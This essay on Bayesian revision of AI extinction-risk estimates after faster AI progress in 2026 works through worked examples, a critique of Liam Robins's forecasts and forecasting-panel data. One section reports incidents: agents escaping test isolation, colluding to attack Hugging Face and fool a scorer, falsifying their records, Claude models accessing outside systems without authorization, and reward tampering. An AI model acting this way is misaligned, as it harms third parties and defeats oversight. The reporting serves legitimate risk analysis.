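| 2%, 6%, 20% | 12.2% → 17.2% | 5.0% → 10.9% |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5.0% → 5.0% | 5.0% → 5.0% |
| 20%, 6%, 2% | 6.8% → 3.1% | 14.0% → 6.8% |

In the second row, danger doesn't depend on speed, so the news changes neither estimate. In the third row, fast progress is safer, as someone who worries mainly about unused computing power might believe, and both estimates fall by about half. Tom is equally surprised in all three rows, so we can't infer from how surprised he is which way he should move his estimates.

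Tom should revise his estimate less if the measure of progress is noisy. When a measurement is as uncertain as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, a good result could easily occur by luck in a slow world. If Tom allows for this by changing the chances of the observed progress from 5%, 25% and 70% to 15%, 35% and 60%, his estimate rises to only 7.9%.

### Evidence about safety that arrived with the speed

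Tom's 10.9% accounts only for how fast AI improved. But evidence also emerged in 2026 about whether companies could control the AI they were building.

The most alarming evidence came from the attack on Hugging Face in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents made contact with one another during a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though agents recognized that it was outside the task OpenAI had given them. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading, so the details are less certain than the overall account.

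OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned goals, and says that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their testing environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behavior emerged more than two months before the attack. The missed warnings may matter as much to a risk estimate as the attack, because many arguments for a low risk depend on companies noticing early failures and responding.

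Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after an outside testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic says its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents partly to motivated reasoning, in which models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

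Some of the evidence is reassuring. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That result isn't conclusive, because an earlier and much smaller search had missed the fourth case, and Claude itself did the second stage of the larger one. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the company found no evidence in the four cases that its models had coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, but also that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment.

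OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails in the company's products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. If so, the attack is more evidence of careless testing than of danger from released models. But OpenAI made this claim after the attack, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it because they hadn't seen the report before it came out.

Anthropic also tested one explanation for the incidents by deliberately training a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tampered with the way it earned rewards. It behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is encouraging because it identifies a cause that companies can work on, but worrying because ordinary flaws in training were enough to produce the behavior. When Anthropic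 froze and checked its training environments in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of them, and it says some flawed ones still get through.

Better AI may also help fix such failures. Anthropic reports encouraging results from methods that Claude devised to reduce alignment failures. But the failures were narrower than those in real products, and the company didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training.

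Both companies paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. It had resumed the tests and most of the training by the end of August. OpenAI temporarily paused training a powerful model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. These pauses show that companies will accept some delay after a serious incident. They are weak evidence that humanity will survive, because a company could easily stop for a few weeks in 2026 and still lose control of its AI in 2035.

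### What to make of the developers' own ratings

A developer's risk rating can change within weeks, so Tom still has to weigh all this himself. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from its most capable publicly available model as very low. Three weeks later, the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in a new report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

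The ratings aren't numerical, so nobody can tell from them whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold. They also concern models that Anthropic had already built, while Tom's estimate covers any AI that anyone might build by 2100, so a "low" rating for the models of 2026 could be correct even if AI causes extinction in 2060.

Developers also have an interest in rating their own models as safe, so reassuring ratings could appear almost regardless of how dangerous the models are. Outside reviews help, but they have limits. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from AI that automates research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their assessment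 of the August report as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

The main argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or abilities to act without detection. The company lists one limitation of this claim, which is that these abilities might be stronger than it believes. If Tom already doubts the claim, a rating that depends on it gives him little extra reassurance.

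A change for the worse is more informative, because the company had no commercial reason to announce one. But Tom still has to ask what prompted it before he counts it as evidence.

### Adding the safety evidence

To include this evidence, Tom needs a likelihood ratio for it. Suppose he decides that, given progress this fast, incidents as serious as those of 2026 had a 60% chance of happening in futures that end in extinction and a 30% chance in the others. His odds after the speed update are 10.9 to 89.1, or about 0.123 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 2, so he doubles those odds to 0.245 to 1, which is a probability of 19.7%.

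He then considers the reassuring evidence, such as Anthropic's search, the work on training flaws and the pauses. He thinks this evidence had a 35% chance of appearing in futures that end in extinction and a 50% chance in the others. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of the two, 0.7, gives 0.172 to 1, or 14.6%. He could apply the two updates in either order, or multiply the two ratios to get 1.4 and go from 10.9% to 14.6% in one step.

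The same combined ratio would raise Nadia's estimate from 17.2% to 22.5%, above the 20% limit. That limit applies only to evidence about speed, which changes the probabilities of the scenarios, whereas evidence about safety can change the conditional risks. If the ratio of 1.4 applies equally in every scenario, the risk in the fast scenario rises from 20% to about 26%.

Both ratios are illustrative, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, would presumably choose a high ratio for the incident. She was one of the three investigators and had expected to find a few agents acting separately to steal answers. Instead, she found hundreds working together, some risking their own tasks to help the group, and many trying to falsify the records of their actions. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she thought this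 was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

One commenter on her post was not surprised at all and wanted to understand why. Another doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. If so, a similar incident could be about as likely in futures where humanity survives, and the ratio would be close to 1. This account fits most of what the investigators found, but it is only partly reassuring. A more capable system that attacked outsiders because it was trying too hard to finish a task could still do great damage.

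### Double counting

Tom has to judge the ratio of 2 with the speed of progress already taken into account. The correct ratio is:

P(incident | extinction and this speed) / P(incident | no extinction and this speed)

If he doesn't account for the speed of AI progress, he may count the same evidence twice, because more capable AI makes many kinds of incident more likely, whether or not extinction follows.

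To see how large the error can be, suppose that an incident like the one at Hugging Face happens in 80% of futures with progress this fast and 20% of futures without it. Suppose also that, within each group, the incident is equally likely whether or not humanity survives. Tom already knows the speed, so the incident gives him no further evidence about extinction, and his estimate should stay at 10.9%.

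But fast progress is more common in the futures that end in extinction, 38% against 16%, so the incident is more common in them too:

P(incident | extinction) = 0.38 × 80% + 0.62 × 20% = 43%

P(incident | no extinction) = 0.16 × 80% + 0.84 × 20% = 30%

Looking at the incident on its own, Tom would calculate a ratio of about 1.4. If he then applied it to the 10.9%, he would get 15.0%. The extra four points would come entirely from counting fast progress a second time.

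Cotra's post separates the speed of AI progress from the behavior of AI agents. She writes that she still expects "extremely rapid advances in capabilities", so the attack had not changed her view of speed. She was surprised by how the agents chose to use their abilities, including their willingness to cooperate and deceive. Tom should likewise ask what behavior he would have expected from agents this capable, and base the ratio on how far their actual behavior differed from that.

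The number of incidents is a poor guide for the same reason. The Los Angeles Times describes a sharp rise in loss-of-control incidents in 2026, but companies were also running far more agents on longer tasks. OpenAI's tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, ten times as many runs will produce ten times as many incidents, even though the agents are no less safe. The rate per run is therefore better evidence of how well aligned the agents are, although the total is a better guide to how much harm to expect.

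Some evidence about the speed of AI progress can be mistaken for a judgment about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes that threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI sped up research. A forecaster who has already updated on METR's separate estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated should not update again on the possibility that the company's models crossed this threshold.

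Safety evidence can also overlap. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed its change of rating from "very low" to "low" to the recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. If Tom's ratio of 2 already covers those incidents and he applies another ratio of 1.5 for the new rating, his estimate rises to 26.9% instead of 19.7%. He should give the rating its own ratio only if it reflects something he doesn't know, such as the private data behind the report. Anthropic's pauses were also a response to the incidents, so Tom should ask how much more likely the pauses were in a safe future, given that the incidents had happened.

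The conditional risks may already account for the evidence. Perhaps Tom put the risk in the fast scenario at 20% because he assumed that hurried companies would ignore warnings and lose control of their agents in tests. If so, seeing this happen confirms his reasoning but shouldn't raise the 20% much. He can check by asking how likely he thought such incidents were in the fast scenario, and what his estimate would have been without them. If he gave them a 90% chance and would have lowered the 20% to 11% if none had happened, seeing them should raise it only to 21%. If he gave them a 10% chance and would have lowered it only to 19%, seeing them should raise it to 29%.

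### Which input matters most

The next table shows what Tom's final estimate of 14.6% would have been if one input had been half or twice as large. When the earlier probability of the fast scenario changes, the slow scenario's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Input | Value used | Final estimate if halved | Final estimate if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio for the safety evidence | 1.4 | 7.9% | 25.5% |
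| Conditional risk in the fast scenario | 20% | 9.4% | 24.6% |
| Earlier probability of the fast scenario | 10% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| How strongly the progress favors the fast scenario over the other two | 14 to 5 over medium, 14 to 1 over slow | 11.7% | 17.9% |
| Conditional risk in the medium scenario | 6% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| Conditional risk in the slow scenario | 2% | 14.4% | 15.1% |

The two inputs with the largest effect are both judgments about danger. The inputs about speed, in the third and fourth rows, have less than half as much effect. Tom could spend months improving his measure of AI progress and still be unsure whether his answer should be nearer 10% or 25%. The slow scenario now has little effect on the answer, because he gives it a probability of only about 17% and thinks it is fairly safe.

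Changing a conditional risk changes Tom's original estimate, his revised one and the size of the change between them. If he had put the risk in the fast scenario at 10%, his estimate would have started at 4.0% and risen to 6.9% after he updated on speed alone. At 40%, it would have started at 7.0% and risen to 18.9%.

A factor of two is also a modest test for the inputs at the top, because people's estimates of the chance of extinction in a fast world differ by much more than that. Forecasters can compare their views on speed with measurements, even if noisy ones, but they have nothing comparable for this chance. With the same observed progress and the same surprise, Tom's final estimate is 4.9% if he halves both of the top two inputs, slightly below the 5.0% he originally published, and 39.5% if he doubles both.

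## When the surprise shows that the forecaster's model was wrong

Tom's calculation assumed that progress would fit his definition of slow, medium or fast. But AI might improve at a pace that was very unlikely even under his fast scenario. He would then have to decide whether to shift probability among the three scenarios or change the list.

Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the forecaster has already written down. If Tom is certain that one of his three hypotheses is true, any other hypothesis has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Adding a fourth hypothesis is a model revision, meaning a change in the assumptions that produce the estimate.

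The calculation also doesn't show him when it needs revising. Suppose the progress had been so fast that its chances in the three scenarios were 0.05%, 0.25% and 0.7%, a hundredth of those in the earlier example. The ratios would be the same, so his estimate would still rise from 5.0% to 10.9%. But his old forecast would have given this progress a probability of only 0.175%, or about 1 in 570, and he would be choosing among three scenarios that all fit the evidence poorly.

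### Signs that a model has failed

Tom should therefore look at the probabilities themselves as well as their ratios. If even the scenario that fits best gave progress this fast less than a 1% chance, either something very unlikely happened or his list of scenarios is incomplete. No fixed threshold separates these cases, and someone who checks 100 indicators should expect about one result this extreme by chance. The measurement may also be wrong, for example because a model cheated on METR's tests, so he should rule that out before revising anything.

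The other sign that the model was wrong is repeated errors in one direction. If a good forecaster revises after each result, the next result should be above their median forecast about half the time. The chance of five results in a row above the median is 1 in 32, and the chance of three in a row in the top tenth of the forecast distribution is 1 in 1,000. We can multiply the probabilities here, unlike those for the tournament's four AI questions, because the forecaster learns from each result before making the next forecast.

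A forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction is probably holding on to an assumption that causes the errors, such as that people will keep doing nearly all AI research. Errors in both directions look more like noise. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026, which doesn't suggest that its model is consistently biased in one direction.

### Repairing the model

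The easiest precaution is to reserve some probability for hypotheses that aren't on the list. The economists Karni and Vierø (2016) give this a formal basis with a model of people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine and have beliefs about how likely such discoveries are.

Suppose Tom had reserved 5% for possibilities he hadn't listed and scaled his three scenarios down to 95%. He would need to guess how likely progress this fast would be if one of those possibilities were true. If he guessed 20%, the news would raise the reserve from 5% to 86%. A reserve of 1% would rise to 54%. This growth would show that his list had failed but not what to believe instead, so his estimate would depend mostly on how dangerous he thinks an unlisted world would be. If he put that risk at 5%, his new estimate would be 5.8%, and if he put it at 30%, it would be 27.3%.

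Tom would have more to base his revision on if he used a weighted average of several models. Suppose he had given his own model a weight of 70% and a colleague's 30%. In the colleague's model, progress this fast had a 5% chance, and the extinction risk was 15% overall and 24% given such progress. Tom's combined estimate starts at 8.0%. After the news he has to update the weights too, because the colleague's model gave the result a much higher probability than his own did. The colleague's model now gets a weight of 92%, and the combined estimate rises to 23.0%. If Tom had left the weights at 70% and 30%, his estimate would have been 14.8%.

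But the colleague has only been right about speed. A model that forecasts capabilities well but exaggerates the danger gains as much weight as one that forecasts them equally well and judges the danger sensibly. Tom can separate speed from danger by using the colleague's forecast of speed and keeping his own 20% as the risk if progress is this fast, which gives 19.3%.

If no existing model predicted the result reasonably well, Tom has to rebuild his own from scratch. He adds a very fast scenario, in which AI does much of the research that improves AI, and reconsiders every number as if he had not seen the result.

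| Speed scenario | Old probability | Rebuilt probability | Conditional risk | Chance of this progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | 40% | 2% | 0.05% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 6% | 0.25% |
| Fast | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Very fast | not listed | 10% | 30% | 30% |

The rebuilt model gives 9.6% before the news and 28.8% after it. Tom should publish both figures beside his original 5.0%. The step from 5.0% to 9.6% corrects a mistake, and the step from 9.6% to 28.8% is the effect of the evidence under the corrected model. If he published only 5.0% and 28.8%, readers would think the evidence had caused the whole increase.

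### Adding a scenario to the list

When Tom added the very fast scenario, he also changed the ratio of his probabilities for slow, medium and fast from 6:3:1 to 4:3:2. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether he may do this. They call the general problem awareness growth, because the person has become aware of a possibility they had never considered. Roussos (2024) writes in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer to it, because it treats all learning as updating prior beliefs.

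The best-known proposal comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Their rule is that becoming aware of something new should leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities alone. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as a condition on any two old events E and F:

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F)

Once Tom has given the very fast scenario 10%, he can use the rule to shrink the others to 54%, 27% and 9%, but it doesn't cover how to choose the 10%.

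Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson think the rule is too strong. Bayesians generally want to change their beliefs as little as possible, which Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* sums up roughly as holding fixed any belief that the learning experience doesn't directly affect. In a summary for a seminar at Stockholm University, they say that keeping the old ratios is "not generally fitting", and they defend a more restricted principle. Tom's case shows why someone might agree. Once he realizes that AI could speed up its own development, he has a new reason to expect fast rather than slow progress, even in worlds where the effect is too weak to make progress very fast.

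Others have loosened the rule. Valenzuela-Stookey, Vierø and a co-author (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Schipper (2025) considers a person who isn't fully confident in their prior (the set of probabilities they started with) and keeps several candidates in mind. Becoming aware of something new can change which candidate looks best, so the person may drop the old prior instead of rescaling it. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) points out that when someone tells us about a possibility, we may also learn something from being told. For example, Tom might first hear of AI speeding up AI research from a report that it is already happening.

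Roussos divides awareness growth into two stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to cover it. On this view, Tom should first decide whether very fast progress is a new possibility or part of an old one. If by "fast" he had meant "anything faster than medium", his list already included very fast progress, so he should take its probability from the 10% he gave to fast progress and leave the probabilities of the other scenarios unchanged.

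The next table shows the results of these choices. In the first row, Tom assigns 2 of those 10 points to the very fast scenario, sets its risk at 30%, and lowers the risk in the rest of the fast scenario to 17.5% so that the average stays at 20%.

| How Tom adds the very fast scenario | Slow, medium, fast, very fast | Corrected old estimate | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the fast scenario | 60%, 30%, 8%, 2% | 5.0% | 25.6% |
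| Keeps the old ratios | 54%, 27%, 9%, 10% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Reconsiders everything | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 9.6% | 28.8% |

The choice nearly doubles the estimate he thinks he should have given originally, but it has little effect on the estimate he should give now, because the evidence for the very fast scenario is so strong. The philosophical dispute would matter more if the evidence were weaker.

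### Evidence the forecaster already has

Tom thought of the very fast scenario only because he had seen the progress, which creates a second problem. Once he knows that the progress happened, its probability is 1 whichever scenario is true. Bayes' rule then leaves the odds of each scenario unchanged, so the progress can't support the very fast scenario. This seems absurd, since the progress is his main reason for believing in that scenario.

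Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and *Unforeseen Evidence* traces it to Glymour's 1980 work. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* gives the standard example. Astronomers already knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when general relativity explained it better than any existing theory. Intuitively, the oddity then counts in favor of relativity, but astronomers could not update on it again.

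Tom gave the new scenario 10% by imagining that he hadn't seen the result, but the result probably influenced him anyway. If he would really have given it 1% before seeing the result, and he keeps the old ratios, his estimate is now 23.0% instead of 29.0%. If he would have given it 0.1%, his estimate is 13.7%.

A commenter on the same post doubts that people can do this exercise honestly, because they never fully forget what they know and so count it twice. The commenter suggests training a language model only on texts from before an event, such as the Battle of Waterloo, and asking it for forecasts. Another commenter doubts that anyone could keep all traces of the outcome out of the training data. The post proposes averaging the effect of each fact over every order in which a person could have learned the facts, so that the actual order doesn't matter. With ten facts there are over 3.6 million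 orders, and the forecaster would still have to imagine not knowing each fact.

It would be easier for Tom to look for someone who described the scenario and gave it a probability before the surprise. In April 2025, for example, *AI 2027* described AI speeding up AI research. A probability written down before the surprise may be wrong, but hindsight can't have inflated it.

*Unforeseen Evidence* connects the two problems. A person who follows the ratio rule perfectly may appear to break it, because becoming aware of a new possibility can also prompt an ordinary update. When the relative probabilities Tom gives the old scenarios change, he should therefore ask whether the idea itself changed them or whether he has already started using the evidence. If he has already used some of the evidence, applying the full likelihoods afterward would count it twice.

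### Saying "oops"

Sometimes the old estimate was just too low, and working out carefully what it implied won't fix it. Carlsmith warns against letting past estimates hold people back in this situation. He imagines a skeptic at 0.00002% who sees some alarming demonstrations and feels that 20% is about right. The old estimate implied less than a one in a million chance of such a change, so the skeptic may be tempted to settle on something much lower than 20%. Carlsmith thinks they should say "oops" and move to whatever now seems right. The old estimate may never have come with any real beliefs about how it would change.

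He gives the same advice to people who were nearly certain of doom and then see signs of hope. He also thinks that when people fail to change their minds, the reason is more often embarrassment, status or loyalty to a group than respect for their old probabilities. For that reason, he thinks others shouldn't make fun of those who do change.

This seems right, but Carlsmith adds that the forecaster's earlier self may have known something the present self overlooks. Saying "oops" also doesn't tell anyone else what the mistake was. Carlsmith could at least explain what was wrong with his own 5%, but a forecaster who can't name the mistake hasn't shown that there was one.

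### Liam Robins's two estimates

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University in 2025, has published enough of his reasoning for others to check a revision of this kind. He put his p(doom) at 2.76% in June 2025, raised it to 3.38% later that month, and raised it to 17.42% in August 2026. He attributes most of the increase to changing his model (Robins 2026, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*).

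In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) started from the "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Anyone who rejects the case for doom should accept at least one of these claims. Robins gave most of them a probability and combined them into a model-based figure, which was 37.5% in the later 2025 version. That seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied his figure by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials did not seem alarmed. These discounts reduce 37.5% to 3.38%.

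In 2026 his model-based figure was 42.2%. He dropped the first and third discounts and replaced the second with a weighted average, giving 60% to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and 40% to his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The sum is correct. To separate the new evidence from the new method, we can run each year's claims through each year's method.

| | Claims as of 2025 | Claims as of 2026 |
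|---|---|---|
| 2025 method | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2026 method | 15.5% | 17.4% |

The change of method accounts for 12 to 14 of the 14 points, depending on the order in which the changes are applied. Robins describes his old discount for superforecasters as a weight of 80%. If he had kept that weight and dropped only the other two discounts, his estimate would have been 9.1%. Cutting the weight to 60%, a figure he calls "largely arbitrary", nearly doubled that estimate.

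Faster progress had a small effect. Robins lowered his probability that "AGI isn't coming soon" from 15% to 5%, where AGI means AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks and "soon" means by 2040. This alone raises the model-based figure from 37.5% to 42.0%. He also lowered his probability that intelligence leads to moral goodness from 30% to 15%, which raises the figure to 46.9%. He then became more hopeful that people could stop a misaligned AI in time and raised his probability for the claim about a safe process and a manageable pace from 20% to 30%, which lowers the figure to 42.2%.

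He raised that last claim because AI incidents had alarmed companies and officials before any catastrophe. He says the past year has "disproven" the fear that AI would jump from harmless to deadly without warning. The incidents were warnings, but AI could still jump suddenly later, so "disproven" is too strong.

### Checking his model

In 2025, Robins called his discounts Bayes factors, or likelihood ratios, but mistakenly multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds. Multiplying the odds would have given 5.1% instead of 3.38%. He doesn't mention this mistake in 2026. His starting point is also unclear. In the debate with Shapira, published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, he weakened all three discounts and ended at 8%, though he said his gut feeling was still about 5%. His estimate has risen fivefold if the starting point is 3.38%, but only doubled if it is 8%.

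The 2026 average also combines different events. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for a catastrophe by 2050 that kills at least 10% of humanity. Robins writes that people should say which meaning of "doom" they have in mind, but his 42.2% covers more than one. His published totals imply that about 9 of those percentage points come from futures in which people align superintelligent AI but peace doesn't follow, perhaps because a dictator controls the AI. Everyone might survive in those futures. Leaving them out lowers the average to about 13.7%.

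Even that estimate relies on Robins's assumption that an AI that seized power would have only a 1% chance of sparing us. A commenter on his 2025 article thought survival under AI rule was more likely than extinction, because keeping people alive would take very few of the AI's resources. If the two were equally likely, the estimate of extinction would be about 7%.

The dates don't match either. Robins's 2025 estimate covered the period up to 2040, while in 2026 he compares his figure with a forecast for 2050. His model also treats any world without AGI by 2040 as safe, which makes sense for estimating the risk by that date but not the risk over all time. Correcting the dates would probably change his answer less than correcting the outcomes, because he thinks AGI by 2040 is 95% likely.

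Shapira warned that the claims on his list aren't independent and that no one can rigorously multiply their probabilities. Multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier claims have failed, but Robins mostly doesn't say whether his do. Three of the claims are that intelligence brings moral goodness, that AI won't try to conquer the universe, and that people can align superintelligence. If these tend to be true or false together, all three are more likely to fail at once than if they were independent. Keeping his individual probabilities but varying how the three claims are linked gives model-based figures from 37% to 53%.

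Robins's averaging method matters much more. He notes that he could have combined the two figures logarithmically, but gives no reason for not doing so. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same 60% and 40% weights, would have given 4.9% instead of 17.42%. He could have kept every new belief about AI, dropped both discounts, cut the superforecasters' weight, and still ended up close to his original estimate.

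### Rebuilding a model to fit a mood

A forecaster with this much freedom can produce almost any number. Before Robins wrote his first article, he believed his p(doom) was between 1% and 5%, and his calculation gave 2.76%. He warned readers to be suspicious of this agreement. A commenter named Jason suggested that Robins might have chosen different discounts if his model had given a different figure. Shapira raised the same worry, and Robins replied that his intuition was low because he already had similar discounts in mind. Outsiders can't determine whether his intuition influenced his choice of discounts, and perhaps Robins can't either.

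Even valid corrections can bias an estimate upward if the forecaster looks for flaws only after alarming news. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 10% risk and has two flaws, one that makes the figure 4 points too low and another that makes it 4 points too high. After fast progress, the worried forecaster looks for reasons the estimate was too low, finds the first flaw and moves to 14%. After slow progress, they don't look and stay at 10%. If both outcomes are equally likely, they can expect their later estimate to average 12%, although correcting both flaws would leave it at 10%.

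To guard against this, forecasters can ask whether they would have corrected the same flaw if progress had been slow. For a flaw that has nothing to do with speed, such as multiplying probabilities instead of odds, the answer should be yes. If they would have left it alone, they should not publish a new number until they have searched equally hard for flaws whose correction would move the estimate the other way. Only fast progress could have exposed the lack of a very fast scenario, so in that case forecasters should instead ask whether equally surprising slow progress would have led them to add a very slow one.

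Robins's changes do fairly well on this test. His discount for past predictions of doom ignored that no one could have survived a correct prediction of extinction, as he had already noted in 2025. One day after his first article appeared, a commenter who worked in government told him to ignore the apparent calm of senior officials. Another soon quoted the head of Google's parent company describing the underlying risk as "pretty high". These objections would have been sound reasons to shrink both discounts even if AI had stalled.

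His reduced trust in superforecasters is harder to defend. He argues that they badly underestimated AI progress and may have underestimated the danger too. He would presumably not have given their forecasts less weight after a slow year. That difference is reasonable if accuracy about AI progress is a guide to accuracy about risk, but the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave no support for that assumption.

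Robins also seems to have done more to follow up the objections that raised his estimate than those that would have lowered it. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the 2025 article, pointed out that, judging by the death tolls of past wars and epidemics, extinction is orders of magnitude less likely than the loss of a tenth of humanity. He asked why AI should be so different. There may be a good answer, since a hostile AI, unlike a virus, could hunt down survivors, but Robins doesn't give one in the 2026 article.

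## How forecasting panels revised their estimates, and how far to defer to them

Robins gave the superforecasters' median a weight of 60%. Most people who estimate AI risk rely partly on other forecasters, who have also had to decide how to respond to faster AI progress than they expected.

### How LEAP's view of AI changed

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Because the institute can ask the same people a question again, it can tell whether an estimate changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

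It first did this in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

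The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Tom and Nadia showed the same pattern. Individual participants moved in both directions, with about 15% raising their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by that much. Greater impact doesn't have to mean greater danger, since 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

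The panel may still be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. In the same survey, the median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success, a stricter version of its usual measure, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December had already happened.

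### Risk estimates in 2022 and 2026

LEAP seems to have first asked about an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, so no one can yet compare its risk estimates between waves. The closest earlier figures come from a similar question in the 2022 tournament. The table gives median probabilities that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the 2022 figures. For 2026, the superforecasters' figures come from insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, and the experts' figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

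| Deadline | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | LEAP experts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2030 is ten times as high as in 2022, although nearly half of the period had passed without a catastrophe. Their estimate for 2100 is only about an eighth higher. We would expect this pattern from people who think dangerous AI will arrive sooner than they thought but be no more dangerous. The tenfold rise is weak evidence, though, because people may choose 0.01% or 0.1% just to mean "hardly any chance", and the two groups of superforecasters may not be the same people.

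The experts' figures fell instead. dig.watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes *The Economist* as reporting that AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The figure from LEAP's experts four years later was less than half that, although AI had beaten experts' forecasts in the meantime. It is more likely that LEAP recruited a different kind of expert than that AI experts became less worried. The tournament looked for specialists in threats to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its experts gave a 20% chance to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 10%. Their lower figure for AI accounts for most of that difference but not all, so the newer panel is probably less worried about catastrophe in general.

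None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk. Tournament participants also forecast extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Their median probabilities of AI causing extinction by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts therefore considered a catastrophe about four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters considered it nearly six times as likely. If the same ratios held in 2026, LEAP's medians would imply an extinction risk of about 1.3% (experts) or 0.4% (superforecasters).

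### What the panel would do if progress is rapid

LEAP's forecasters have already said how much rapid progress would change their estimates. If the median expert learned that progress was rapid, their estimate would rise from 5% to 10% for 2100, from 2% to 5% for 2050, and from 0.3% to 1% for 2030. Superforecasters' estimates also roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress, according to insider.gr.

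If one person held all the experts' medians, that person could give rapid progress at most a 30% chance, because 30% of 1% accounts for all of the 0.3% for 2030. But medians taken from many people don't have to be consistent with one another. A critic of the panel objects that even its slow scenario describes very capable AI by 2030. If so, comparing the scenarios leaves out worlds in which progress stalls, and understates how much speed matters.

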